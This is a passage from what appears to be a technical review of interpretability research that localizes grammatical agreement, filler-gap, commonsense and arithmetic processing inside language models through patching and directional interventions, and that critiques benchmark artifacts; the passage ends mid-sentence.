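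### What CausalGym measured

Arora and colleagues compared seven ways of finding a direction in the residual stream that carries a grammatical feature. Instead of replacing a whole vector, as ordinary patching does, they changed its value along that one direction:

b′ = b + ((s − b) · a) a

Here b is the model's state on the base prompt, s is its state at the matching position in the other prompt, and a is a unit vector. If b has a component of 2 along a and s has a component of 5, the intervention adds 3 along a and leaves the rest of b unchanged.

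The intervention's score was the log odds-ratio, which measures how far the intervention shifts the odds between the two answers. Suppose "is" starts out 20 times as probable as "are", and after the intervention "are" is 5 times as probable as "is". The odds have shifted by a factor of 100, so the log odds-ratio is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. This equals the change in the logit difference.

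The best-known of the seven methods is distributed alignment search, or DAS, which adjusts the direction a until the intervention makes the model give the other prompt's answer. The rest choose a direction without using the model's answers. For example, a linear probe uses the direction that best separates the two classes of prompt, and difference in means subtracts one class's average state from the other's. Because DAS is trained to change the model's answers, it has an advantage on a test of whether interventions change them. Arora and colleagues therefore adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task, replacing the answers with arbitrary words ("dog" for one class and "give" for the other), and again measured selectivity as the gap between the real task and the control. The table gives the results for Pythia 1B, averaged over all tasks.

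| Method | Log odds-ratio | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference in means | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| k-means clustering | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Principal component | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Pythia is a family of models trained on the same data in the same order, with copies saved throughout training. DAS had by far the largest effect in all nine Pythia sizes tested, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, but linear probes were more selective from 160 million parameters upwards. Much of DAS's effect comes from its ability to force the model to produce an answer, so a large effect by itself is weak evidence that the model represents the feature at that location.

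Arora and colleagues also used the saved copies of Pythia 1B to see how the model learns two harder tasks, the polarity task in the table of examples and a filler-gap task in which the gap follows a long phrase, as in "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of". In the finished model, information about the negation in the polarity task moves from "No" to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones, where the model uses it to predict "any".

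The model learned this route in stages. At training step 1,000, the effect appeared only at the first word and the final verb. By step 2,000, "has" also mattered in the middle layers, and by step 3,000 so did "that". On the filler-gap task, the model was using the filler, the following "the" and the last word by step 2,000, and began using the main verb after step 10,000. Arora and colleagues conclude that models learn both mechanisms in discrete stages.

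Kumon and Yanaka, who also studied checkpoints of Pythia 1B, describe a steady rise in the effects for filler-gap sentences. A common construction, as in "The man knows who…", came close to its final scores by step 4,000, while a much rarer one had not reached its final scores by step 10,000. The two accounts may be compatible, because new positions can join the route abruptly while the overall effect grows smoothly. But both accounts are based on few checkpoints. Kumon and Yanaka used six, and a sudden jump between two of them would look the same as a gradual rise.

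### Agreement neurons and heads

The earliest localization result came in 2019, when Lakretz and colleagues switched off units in an LSTM and identified the ones responsible for number agreement. Finlayson and colleagues then looked for agreement neurons in transformers. They studied five sizes of GPT-2, plus Transformer-XL and XLNet, using 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures.

They first measured how strongly each model responds to the subject's number. Let G be the probability of the right verb form divided by the probability of the wrong one. The total effect of swapping a singular subject for a plural one, or the reverse, is then

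total effect = G(singular) × G(plural) − 1

A model that prefers the right verb by 50 to 1 after a singular subject and by 80 to 1 after a plural one has a total effect of 3,999. In GPT-2, the effect was between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb directly followed its subject. Adding adverbs between the subject and verb ("The father openly and deliberately avoids") raised the effect, perhaps because adverbs signal that a verb is coming. Adding a phrase with another noun ("The mother behind the cars approves") lowered it. Both examples put the verb the same distance from the subject, so distance alone cannot explain the drop. Larger models did not consistently show larger effects.

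To find the neurons responsible, Finlayson and colleagues patched one neuron at a time with its value for the other subject. In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL they found two mechanisms, one of which was active only when the subject and verb were adjacent. XLNet, which is trained on sentences in many different word orders, used a single mechanism in both cases. The models used similar sets of neurons for sentences with similar structures. The same intervention on GPT-2's attention heads gave inconsistent results.

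Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, did find heads that stood out in a later model, Gemma 2B. They used CausalGym's agreement sentences in which a relative clause follows the subject ("The executive that embarrassed…"). They patched activations from the clean run into the corrupted one and measured the logit difference between verb forms such as "has" and "have". One head in layer 13 had the largest effect. A head in layer 17 also shifted the difference toward the correct form, and another in the same layer shifted it the other way.

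The layer-13 head writes the subject's number along a single direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural ones at the other. A neuron in the same layer's MLP block reads this signal. A positive activation promotes "are" and "were", and a negative one promotes "is", "has" and "was". The head spreads its attention over the whole prompt instead of concentrating on the subject. This fits another of the paper's patching results, which shows that the word "that" and the verb after it have already received information from the subject by the middle layers. The subject's number reaches the end of the prompt through the words in between, as the negation does in Pythia.

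### The same parts in different languages

Ferrando and Costa-jussà repeated the analysis on Spanish sentences and found the same three heads serving the same functions. They then took the number direction from the English sentences and added it to the layer-13 head's output while the model read Spanish, which changed the predicted verb from singular to plural. Subtracting the direction changed plural to singular, and the model's other top predictions mostly stayed the same. This is stronger evidence that the two languages share a mechanism than the matching heads are, because a direction taken from English changed the verb's number in Spanish.

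This result was tested only on forms of "to be" and "to have". The number neuron is also less consistent outside the test set. When it is supposed to signal a singular, it also promotes the plural verbs "sembrano" in Italian and "continúan" in Spanish. In Gemma 2 2B, a newer model, Ferrando and Costa-jussà again found one dominant head, but the English direction fully reversed the Spanish verb's number only for plural subjects.

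In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families. They used prompts that imitate a grammar-book entry, in the form "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]". They patched every attention head, mapped how much each one restored the right verb ending, and correlated the maps between languages within each model. Maps for two languages whose verbs change with the subject were more alike than maps for one such language and one whose verbs do not change, such as Chinese.

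English provides an internal check because its present-tense verbs change only in the third person singular ("she speaks"). In every model, the English map moved closer to those of the conjugating languages only when the verb required the "-s". Because both conditions use English, general familiarity with the language cannot explain the shift.

Gidi and colleagues also report that the heads shared by two languages attend to similar things, with an average similarity of about 0.93. But they sorted attention into only three categories (the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else), and about 69 per cent of it went to "everything else" in conjugating languages, so most profiles were bound to look alike. The prompts are also limited because the pronoun is right next to the verb and, as they acknowledge, a model could handle a conjugation table differently from an ordinary sentence.

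### Do different kinds of agreement share parts?

In English, a determiner also agrees with its noun ("this book", "these books"), and a reflexive pronoun with the word it refers to ("the girl hurt herself"). Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared these in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They ran the localizer described earlier, the t-test that keeps the top 1 per cent of units, on every BLiMP phenomenon in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

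The selection is stable. The units selected using one half of the sentences for a phenomenon overlapped by 63 to 95 per cent with those selected using the other half. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues instead selected units by comparing two arbitrary groups of grammatical sentences, the overlap was about 1 per cent. The table shows the average overlap between pairs of different phenomena.

| Pairs compared | Average overlap of selected units (%) |
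|---|---|
| Both about determiner–noun agreement | 68.9 |
| Both about subject–verb agreement | 40.3 |
| Both about reflexives and other anaphors | 23.1 |
| From two different agreement categories | 15.3 to 23.2 |
| One about agreement, one about something else | 5.7 to 8.2 |

Within most other BLiMP categories, the phenomena shared far fewer units. No unit ranked in the top 1 per cent for all 67 phenomena, and the most widely shared one, in Gemma, ranked that high for 52. Kryvosheieva and colleagues infer that models have no general-purpose syntax units but treat agreement as a category. Hanna and colleagues, who compared whole circuits, likewise found little overlap among their formal language tasks.

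A control experiment by Kryvosheieva and colleagues complicates the agreement result. They replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changes the meaning without breaking any rule. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3 per cent. They point out that this is below the overlap between agreement categories, but it is well above the 5.7 to 8.2 per cent for other kinds of syntax. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to any unexpected word, and BLiMP's ungrammatical sentences would also contain such words.

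Ablation gives mixed support. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on the phenomenon by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. Much of that average comes from Gemma, where accuracy fell by 20.9 points, and Mistral, where it fell by 12.7. In DeepSeek it fell by only 0.8, so the units are unlikely to be essential there. Selected units still had a larger effect than random ones under mean ablation, so the unnatural value of zero does not explain the whole difference.

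The method also allows comparisons between languages. In Gemma, agreement units for Russian overlapped with those for English by 10.0 per cent on average, and those for Chinese by 2.2 per cent. For subject–verb agreement in 90 languages, the overlap ranged from 71.8 per cent between Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero between Tamil and Breton. Among the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, those with more similar syntax shared more units. This agrees with the findings of Gidi and colleagues, who used different components and a different test. In both studies, many components were specific to one language.

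### Filler-gap dependencies and polarity items

Questions, relative clauses and several other constructions involve a filler and a gap, and linguists have long held that they share an underlying structure. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether language models also process these constructions in a shared way. They trained a DAS direction on some constructions, such as "I know who the man liked", and applied it to others, such as the cleft "It was the boy that the man liked". This partly answers the objection that a DAS direction may merely force the answers in its training sentences, since such a direction would have no obvious reason to work in a different construction.

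Transfer was strong across the seven constructions in Pythia 1.4B, and results were similar in the two larger Pythia models. Transfer to two controls was significantly weaker. One was subject–verb agreement, which links words at a similar distance but has no gap. The other used pairs like "ran" and "liked", where the verb alone determines whether a full stop or "him" should come next. A direction that simply meant "end the sentence here" would have transferred to this second control.

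The constructions were far from fully sharing a mechanism. Transfer tended to run from common constructions to rarer ones, although it was weak from relative clauses, the most common of all. Even within a single construction, transfer was stronger when the fillers in both sentences were people, or both were things. The grammatical dependency is the same for "who" and "what", so the model's version of it is partly tied to particular kinds of word. A direction trained on single clauses also worked poorly across much of a longer sentence with an embedded clause, recovering only near the final verb.

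Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, applied the same method to a model the size of GPT-2 small trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 12. They used questions ("What did the student read?") and topicalization, where the object moves to the front ("The author, the teacher liked"). When a direction was tested on the construction it came from, it scored 10.56 for questions and 9.79 for topicalization. Transfer from topicalization to questions scored 7.82, and transfer from questions to topicalization scored 6.21. They had predicted the opposite ranking because questions are much more common. The gap disappeared in copies of the model trained for longer. They warn that punctuation could have influenced the results, since the correct answers are full stops and question marks.

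DAS shows that constructions share a direction in the residual stream, but different heads could write to it in each construction. Kumon and Yanaka therefore used patching, which needs no training, on individual heads and MLP blocks. They varied the fillers and the answers so that a single word such as "who" could not explain the result, and added a control about capital cities ("Paris is the capital of") with a similar distance between the linked words. In Pythia 1B, a few heads in the middle layers (two in layer 7 and one in layer 9) carried the information to the final verb in all seven filler-gap constructions. The capital-city sentences gave a different pattern. The filler-gap pattern also appeared in naturally occurring sentences, which few localization studies have checked. Strengthening the components they found improved the models' accuracy on separate tests of grammatical judgement.

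For polarity items such as "any", Kumon and Yanaka compared eight licensing contexts, including negation ("No student"), "only", conditionals, questions and superlatives. The important heads and MLP blocks changed from one context to the next, and information moved earlier in the negation sentences than in the others. Kumon and Yanaka suggest this is because licensing depends on the licensor's meaning, which varies with the context, as well as on its place in the sentence. Polarity is therefore too broad a category for localization, since a component found with "No" may play no part in processing "any" after "if".

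### Structure or shortcut?

A model can choose the right word by using a shortcut, such as matching the verb to the nearest noun. The components found would then be the ones that implement the shortcut. The table applies three shortcuts to four structures that Finlayson and colleagues used.

| Prompt | Right verb | Nearest noun | First noun | Plural if any noun is plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete | confuses | Right | Right | Right |
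| The mother behind the cars | approves | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| The friend that the lawyers | like | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The farmer that the parents love | confuses | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

None of the three succeeds on every row, so a set needs both kinds of intervening material to exclude them all. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's prompts keep the intervening words the same in both members of a pair. A component that carries only the number of the nearest noun gives the same output on both, so patching cannot select it. But the subject is always the first noun, so their layer-13 head might carry the first noun's number instead of the subject's. Testing the head on "The friend that the lawyers" would help to decide. Gidi and colleagues' prompts exclude neither possibility because they contain only one candidate.

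Passing all four rows wouldn't show that a model relies only on sentence structure. GPT-2 preferred the right verb more strongly when the noun between subject and verb had the same number as the subject, so the intervening noun has some influence. One of GPT-2's two mechanisms works only when subject and verb are adjacent, so a component found with "The athlete" may play no part in the harder sentences.

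Word frequency is easier to deal with. GPT-2 handled plural subjects better than singular ones in every structure, which could reflect a bias toward plural verb forms regardless of the subject. Such a bias raises G for plural subjects and lowers it for singular ones by the same factor, so it cancels when Finlayson and colleagues multiply the two. It also cancels in the logit difference if the researcher compares the clean and counterfactual prompts.

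Familiar word pairs are more troublesome, because a model could have memorised a common phrase such as "dogs bark". Finlayson and colleagues therefore generated their prompts from random combinations of nouns and verbs. Nonce words, which are invented for the test, guard against memorisation more strongly. A noun such as "blorvet" is unlikely to appear in the training text, so a model that continues "The blorvet near the cabinets" with "is" and "The blorvets near the cabinets" with "are" is probably not recalling a phrase. It could still be relying on the "-s" ending, which marks number but doesn't show which noun is the subject, so prompts with nonce words also need an intervening noun. Nonce words are also awkward to patch, because a tokenizer usually breaks them into several pieces, and the tokens of the singular and plural may not align. All the localization studies of transformers described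 here used real words.

The usual polarity pair does less to rule out other explanations than the agreement pair does. Replacing "No" with "The" changes the grammar, but it also removes a word that often appears near "any", so a component that detects "no" anywhere in the sentence would look just like one that tracks licensing. "The athlete that loved no ministers has landed" separates them, because "no" is inside the relative clause, where it cannot license a later "any". If a component still promotes "any" there, it is responding to the presence of "no" rather than to licensing.

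For filler-gap dependencies, using varied fillers rules out the possibility that the model is responding only to the word "who", and topicalized sentences have no question word. But the model could still be following a cruder rule of leaving out the object whenever a filler has appeared. This rule always works on the sentences Boguraev and colleagues used, because the filler is the object in all of them. It fails on "The man knows who liked", where "who" is the subject and "liked" still needs an object.

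## Commonsense tasks and why they are harder to use

In "The authors near the senators", grammar determines which verb is right and which word it depends on. Commonsense tasks rely on looser expectations that most people share but seldom put into words. Some are physical (ice melts in the sun), some are social (people resent insults), and some are about how situations usually unfold (a friend who gets a phone call may be busy). In a commonsense test, a model must use these expectations to pick the most sensible of several readings, continuations or statements.

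### What counts as common sense

Several other abilities look similar to commonsense. Factual recall, as in "France, whose capital,", retrieves a fact that a person could look up. The school science questions in ARC need knowledge that is taught. Entity tracking needs only the text. In the task that Hanna and colleagues use, the prompt states that the apple is in Box F, and the model later has to complete "Box F contains the".

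Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* that a factual question often has one right answer, whereas a commonsense question can have many. The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but an apple can be green, red or yellow, and people eat rice, meat and bread. A logit difference between two words therefore works for the Eiffel Tower's location but can mislead after "People eat", where a patch might move probability from "rice" to "bread" without making the output any less sensible.

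Researchers differ on whether to separate common sense from factual knowledge. Hanna and colleagues follow a scheme that groups both as world knowledge. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, separate them, and their results give some support for doing so. They trained nine models to predict any word with the right meaning, so that "attached" or "put" could count as well as "placed". This improved accuracy on ARC and another knowledge test, but not on three commonsense benchmarks, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. They suggest that learning synonyms improves a model's knowledge of facts and words but does little for its predictions about physical events and everyday situations. Flaws in the commonsense benchmarks could also have hidden a gain.

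Only one of the ten tasks in Hanna and colleagues' study, the one about capital cities, tests world knowledge alone. They left out social reasoning because models are generally poor at it. The study covers common sense only if one classifies IOI, the task with Mary, John and the drink, as a commonsense task.

### Is IOI a commonsense task?

Hanna and colleagues label IOI as situation modelling or world knowledge. They reason that John has the drink and cannot give it to himself, so the recipient must be Mary. But English grammar also disfavours "John gave a drink to John", since a speaker who meant one person would say "himself". A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model knows anything about giving.

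Evidence about the mechanism is a stronger reason for doubt. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small copies the name that appears only once, and that the extra sentence about Mary's good day often misled it, even though that sentence doesn't affect who holds the drink. Hanna and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-2 medium in which many of the same mechanisms answered questions about the colours of objects on a table, a task that doesn't involve giving.

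GPT-2 small is a weak model. The five models that Hanna and colleagues studied are far larger and might use the meaning of "gave", which would support calling IOI a commonsense task. Hanna and colleagues' counterfactual would not reveal this, because "Bob gave a drink to" changes a name but keeps the giving, so components that represent the giving would have much the same output in both runs. Without evidence from counterfactuals that change the event, it is safer to treat IOI as a test of tracking names in a text.

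### Which commonsense items allow a clean comparison

The main commonsense tasks take very different forms. The PIQA and EWoK examples below imitate the style of each benchmark.

| Task | Example | What must change to make another answer right | What the model chooses between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas, WinoGrande | Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful | "successful" becomes "available" | Two names |
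| HellaSwag | A woman chases a dog around outside, trying to give it a bath | Much of the story | Four long endings |
| PIQA | To cool a drink quickly, put it in a bowl of ice (or sand) | The goal | Two methods |
| Plausibility judgements | Soil absorbs oil | One noun or verb | "True" and "False" |
| EWoK | Anna is heavier than Ben. Anna (or Ben) goes down on the seesaw | The two names swap places | Two short sentences |

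Winograd pairs, such as the one about the trophy and the suitcase, most closely resemble the syntax tasks. WinoGrande is a larger, crowd-sourced set in the same form. Word order makes these pairs difficult to use. Most current language models process text from left to right, so at "he" the model has not yet reached "successful" or "available", and its activity there is identical in both sentences. A researcher can add a question about the pronoun at the end, as in the trophy prompt, but this adds a second task. A researcher can also replace "he" with each name in turn and compare the probability of the words that follow. This needs no question, but it takes two runs per sentence, and those runs use different names.

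HellaSwag is much harder to use. For the story about the dog, a sensible ending might be "She gets the dog wet and it runs away again". Researchers often score an ending by the average log-probability of its tokens. Suppose each of the ten words is one token, and a patch removes the model's association between baths and getting wet. The log-probability of "wet" might fall from −1 to −4, which lowers the average by 0.3. A patch that only makes the model less fluent, lowering the log-probability of every word by 0.3, would lower the average by the same amount. The endings also differ in wording and often in length, so researchers cannot patch from one to another at matching positions.

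The best fix for HellaSwag is to cut the ending just before the word that depends on the story and write a second story that requires a different word. This amounts to writing a new task that keeps little of HellaSwag.

PIQA's answers can be short, but goals with different answers can differ in several words. For example, "To cool a drink quickly, put it in a bowl of" should continue with "ice", and "To keep a candle upright, put it in a bowl of" could continue with "sand". The prompts have the same number of words, but three words differ. Patching would therefore pick up components that distinguish drinks from candles, along with any that compute what ice and sand are good for. Changing one word at a time would help to separate these components, but most of the prompts in between ("To keep a drink upright…") have no clear answer.

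Plausibility judgements allow one-word changes to the input and one-word answers. Gupta and colleagues used two datasets, PEP3k and 20Q, whose statements include "Soil absorbs oil" (true) and "Tree kick ball" (false). Replacing "Tree" with "Boy" would make the second statement true. But the labels are sometimes debatable. 20Q labels "Furnishings make noise" as false, although chairs can creak.

EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge) is the most promising starting point. Each item has two similar contexts and two similar target sentences, and each target is plausible after only one of the contexts. If a researcher rewrites the seesaw item so that the name comes last ("Anna is heavier than Ben. The one who goes down on the seesaw is"), the score can be the logit difference between "Anna" and "Ben". Swapping the names changes the answer but not the words used, so a model can't find the answer from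 word associations alone. It could still succeed by always repeating the first name, so the dataset also needs "Anna is lighter than Ben", where the answer is "Ben". Across the four combinations of name order and adjective, neither the order nor the adjective alone determines the answer. As with the trophy and the suitcase, each template still covers only one piece of knowledge.

### Benchmarks that models can answer without the question

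A model may also reach the right answer without using the expectation that an item is meant to test. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) raised this doubt about Winograd schemas and SWAG, HellaSwag's predecessor. The model BERT soon scored over 86 per cent on SWAG, close to the human score of 88, according to *HellaSwag* (2019). To make the test harder, HellaSwag's creators generated wrong endings with the original GPT model and kept those that a model rated as plausible but people found nonsensical.

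In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) audited the result. They had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 questions in the public validation set, and compared a sample of its verdicts with those of human annotators. The wrong endings contained a grammatical error or typo in 68.6 per cent of questions, and the right ending did in 24.1 per cent. In 85.1 per cent of questions, at least one wrong ending was implausible in itself, such as one that lists four materials for a car seat, all of them vinyl.

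Chizhov and colleagues then showed the models only the endings, without the story. On average, 68 per cent of the models' choices stayed the same. All ten models in one comparison answered the same 18 per cent of questions correctly without the story, which would almost never happen by guessing. Llama 3.2 1B was also more accurate when the right ending was the longest, at 72 per cent compared with 59 per cent otherwise.

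The 68 per cent figure makes HellaSwag look somewhat worse than it is, because even a model that understood the story perfectly would make the same choice without the story whenever the right ending was also the best written. When Qwen 2.5 32B scored the endings by their probability, it was right on 60 per cent of questions both with and without the story, and on another 24 per cent only with it. Chizhov and colleagues accept that the benchmark still gives some useful information about a model's abilities. They ran the same check on other benchmarks with Gemma 3 12B.

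| Benchmark | Guessing (%) | With the question (%) | Without the question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 79.2 | 64.6 |
| PIQA | 50 | 86.4 | 77.1 |
| Global PIQA, English part | 50 | 84.6 | 79.7 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 58.9 | 49.8 |

Global PIQA is a manually corrected, multilingual version of PIQA. It contains fewer language errors, but the model's score depended even less on the question, so correcting the wording doesn't solve the problem. A high score without the question is less of a problem for PIQA than for HellaSwag, because one method may be physically absurd whatever the goal, and rejecting it still takes physical knowledge. Accuracy on WinoGrande falls to chance without the question, as it should on a good test, but Gemma scored only nine points above chance with the question included.

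A circuit found with HellaSwag might consist of components that detect clumsy writing. To guard against this, a researcher could keep only the questions that the model answers correctly with the story and wrongly without it. For Qwen 2.5 32B, that would leave about 2,400 questions, which is plenty. But the selection would be specific to that model, and the remaining questions would still lack matched counterfactuals. Chizhov and colleagues released a software package, BenCheck, that automates the comparison with and without the story and also checks answer lengths, answer positions and language errors. They warn that discarding every faulty HellaSwag question would leave mostly how-to instructions from one website.

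### Do models use plausibility as people do?

Even well-written items are useless for localization if plausibility has no effect on the language model's answers. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, tested for this effect in Turkish with sentences such as "The bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters was very strong". Grammatically, either person could have run away, but a model is more likely to flee reporters than a bodyguard is. Karakaş wrote 40 sentences, half favouring each noun, and had separate raters confirm which reading was more plausible.

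The 86 Turkish speakers in the analysis shifted strongly towards the more plausible reading. Karakaş tested three language models by comparing the average log-probability of two continuations, one for each reading, whereas the people answered a direct question about who had done what. The models' shifts were weak, unstable or in the wrong direction. Two of the models were small, and the third, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current models. It still shows why a researcher should first measure whether plausibility changes a model's answers at all. The independent ratings are also worth copying, because they would expose debatable labels like the one for noisy furniture.

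### Choosing an answer and choosing its letter

Multiple-choice questions avoid long answers because the model only has to produce a letter. But the resulting circuit may reveal little about how the model worked out the answer, as with the question about the tiger's stripes.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes earlier evidence from Chinchilla-70B, a closed model. Lieberum and colleagues found "correct letter heads", attention heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the right option's letter and promote that letter. The heads seemed to rely on the letter's place in the list, and the pattern held only partly when the options had labels other than A, B, C and D. Such heads would show up on a physics question as well as on a question about manners.

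*Answer, Assemble, Ace* uses a synthetic task that separates knowledge from the ability to handle the format. MIB's colour questions are an expanded version of this task. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) summarises the earlier paper as finding that heads in the middle layers are important for predicting the answer's letter. The evidence came from patching at the last token and from converting intermediate activity into token scores as if it were the model's final output. The 2026 paper treats multiple choice as two stages, in which the model first decides on an option and then connects it to a symbol.

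Mueller and colleagues tested a similar idea in MIB. They proposed that the model first represents the correct option's position in the list, a number from 1 to 4, and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the correct colour is fourth in a list labelled A to D, so the answer is D. In the counterfactual, the correct colour is second and the labels are P, Q, R and S, so the answer is Q. The model should answer B, the second letter in the original list, if a patch transfers only the position, and Q if it transfers the letter.

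Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches after which the model gives the predicted answer. Mueller and colleagues measured it at the last token and at the correct option's letter, using only questions the model had answered correctly. They compared several ways of choosing what to patch, including DAS and swapping the whole vector, which requires no training. The table gives the accuracy in the best layer, with the average over layers in brackets.

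| Questions and model | Position, DAS (%) | Position, whole vector (%) | Letter, DAS (%) | Letter, whole vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (Easy), Gemma-2 2B | 88 (76) | 74 (43) | 94 (88) | 100 (63) |
| ARC (Easy), Llama-3.1 8B | 84 (74) | 72 (47) | 99 (88) | 100 (68) |
| Colours, Gemma-2 2B | 93 (77) | 77 (44) | 97 (95) | 100 (61) |
| Colours, Llama-3.1 8B | 91 (77) | 68 (46) | 100 (94) | 100 (77) |

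As in CausalGym, some of DAS's success may come from its training. Whole-vector patching involves no such training, and in the best layer about seven in ten patches still transferred the option's position without its letter. The two results together are good evidence that these models represent an option's position separately from its letter.

They do not locate any scientific knowledge. The model needs that knowledge to get from the question to the position of the right answer, and Mueller and colleagues deliberately did not specify how it does this. The average scores for position are also nearly the same for ARC as for the colour questions, which require no outside knowledge.

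A researcher can reduce the confound by scoring the answer's own words instead of its letter, if those words are short. For the seesaw item, this means comparing "Anna" with "Ben" without offering options A and B. If the answers are too long for that, the researcher can first find the components that matter for the colour questions and exclude them, since any that also matter for a commonsense task probably handle the format. This could wrongly discard a component that handles both the format and the commonsense reasoning. A useful second check is to run the same item with and without letters and keep the components that matter in both versions.

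### What interventions have found

Two studies from 2023 used interventions to study commonsense judgements directly. Both focused on models from 2019 with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so they offer little direct evidence about current models. Research on multiple-choice questions has used newer models, but as recently as 2025, Mueller and colleagues described their work on ARC as the first causal investigation of how models perform on that benchmark.

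In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) studied Winograd sentences. They avoided the word-order problem by using masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the text on both sides. For "Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't successful", they compared the probabilities of "Paul" and "George" in the gap. They built 200 sentence pairs, each in several versions.

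| Version | Sentence | What differs within the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't successful | "successful" or "available" |
| Syntax only | They tried to call George but ___ weren't (hidden word) | "weren't" or "wasn't" |
| Synonym | Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available | "available" or "accessible" |

The largest ALBERT model did best among the masked models. Its preference shifted in the right direction on 81.5 per cent of the context pairs, but it preferred the right name in both sentences on only 31.5 per cent, compared with 94.1 per cent for people. The main layer-by-layer analysis used only the 58 pairs that ALBERT got fully right in both the context and syntax versions.

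Yamakoshi and colleagues swapped the model's activity between the two sentences of a pair. Swapping it at the words "successful" and "available" strongly changed the answer in the early layers, and this effect began to fade around layer 9. By then, swaps at the gap, the two names and other words had begun to affect the answer. Swaps between synonyms had no significant effect, so the model was not responding to just any change of word.

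ALBERT reuses the same 64 attention heads in every layer, and 23 of them had a significant effect in at least one layer. Heads 8 and 11 carried information from the clue word to neutral places such as the comma, and heads 45 and 53 passed it on to the names. In the last layer, head 60 determined the answer by attending from the gap to one of the names. In the syntax version, the information travelled more directly from the verb to the gap. Some heads were active in both versions, but many had an effect in only one.

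Yamakoshi and colleagues suggest that the longer route may build a simple model of the situation. Distance could explain part of the difference, because the verb is always next to the gap and the clue word can be farther away. They also consider a shortcut in which a model can prefer "pie" to "boat" without using the rest of the sentence, if the gap comes before "was tasty". An additional analysis suggested that this shortcut was unlikely to explain their results, but they call the differences between the two versions highly exploratory. Patching one head at a time can also miss heads that can substitute for each other.

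Gupta and colleagues studied plausibility judgements in GPT-2 Large and XL. Without further training, GPT-2 XL judged 51.3 per cent of PEP3k statements correctly, which is close to chance, and no layer stood out. After they trained it on labelled statements, its accuracy rose to 77.1 per cent, and early MLP blocks had a clear effect at the last token of whichever word was corrupted. This directly supports choosing tasks that the model can do. However, the model had learned the judgement they located from labelled examples, so it may differ from anything the model did before that training.

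Gupta and colleagues corrupted the words with random noise, the method that exaggerated the role of MLP blocks when Zhang and Nanda tested factual recall in the same model. They also provided a second kind of evidence by editing the weights of a few early layers to correct wrong verdicts. On a new set of PEP3k statements, the best edit raised the F1 score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, from 76.5 to 91.9, while further training raised it to only 80.9.

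The best edits often targeted different layers from those where corrupting the input had the largest effect. Corrupting the object of a sentence had the largest effect in layer 12, but the best edit at the object changed layers 3 to 5. For verbs, the effect peaked in layer 5 and the best edit changed layers 6 to 8. The paper also cites research showing that this kind of edit can work in many early layers, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where a model makes a judgement.

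The edits were not very specific either. After the best PEP3k edit, the model changed 42 per cent of its answers to related statements that should have stayed the same. Gupta and colleagues also tested statements that explain the corrections, such as that kicking a ball requires legs, which is why a tree cannot kick one. The model accepted 31.1 per cent of these explanations, the same as before the edit, so correcting its answers had not made it any better at recognising the reasons for them.

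## Arithmetic and mathematical reasoning tasks

In arithmetic tasks, unlike most commonsense tasks, researchers know the right answer and the possible intermediate steps in advance. Different ways of adding use different steps, so the result of an intervention should depend on which way the model adds. For example, a researcher might take one intermediate value from 30 + 47 = 77 and insert it while the model is working out 17 + 25 = 42.

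| How the model might add | Value taken from 30 + 47 | Predicted answer to 17 + 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Column by column, with a carry | The carry, 0 instead of 1 | 32 |
| A rough estimate combined with an exact last digit | The last digit, 7 instead of 2 | 37 or 47 |
| Recalling the whole sum as a single fact | None, since there are no steps | 42 or 77, but nothing in between |

Comparing numbers requires only knowing their order. If a war began in 1732, for instance, any later year is a possible end. Calculation requires one exact number. Word problems also require reading and choosing the right operations, and multi-step problems require several calculations in sequence, which models usually write out. Most localization work uses comparison and calculation because the answer can be one token. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), for example, restricts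 its sums to single-token numbers so that the circuit does not include components the model uses to produce longer answers.

### Comparing two years

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) is an early and unusually detailed study of number comparison in GPT-2 small. It used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". On average, the total probability the model gave to endings above the start year was 81.7 percentage points higher than the total for all other endings.

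For the counterfactual, they changed the start year to 1701. Almost every ending is then correct, so a component that promotes later years will also promote endings from 02 to 32, which are wrong for the original prompt. Patching this activity along individual paths, working backwards from the output, revealed a sequence of steps:

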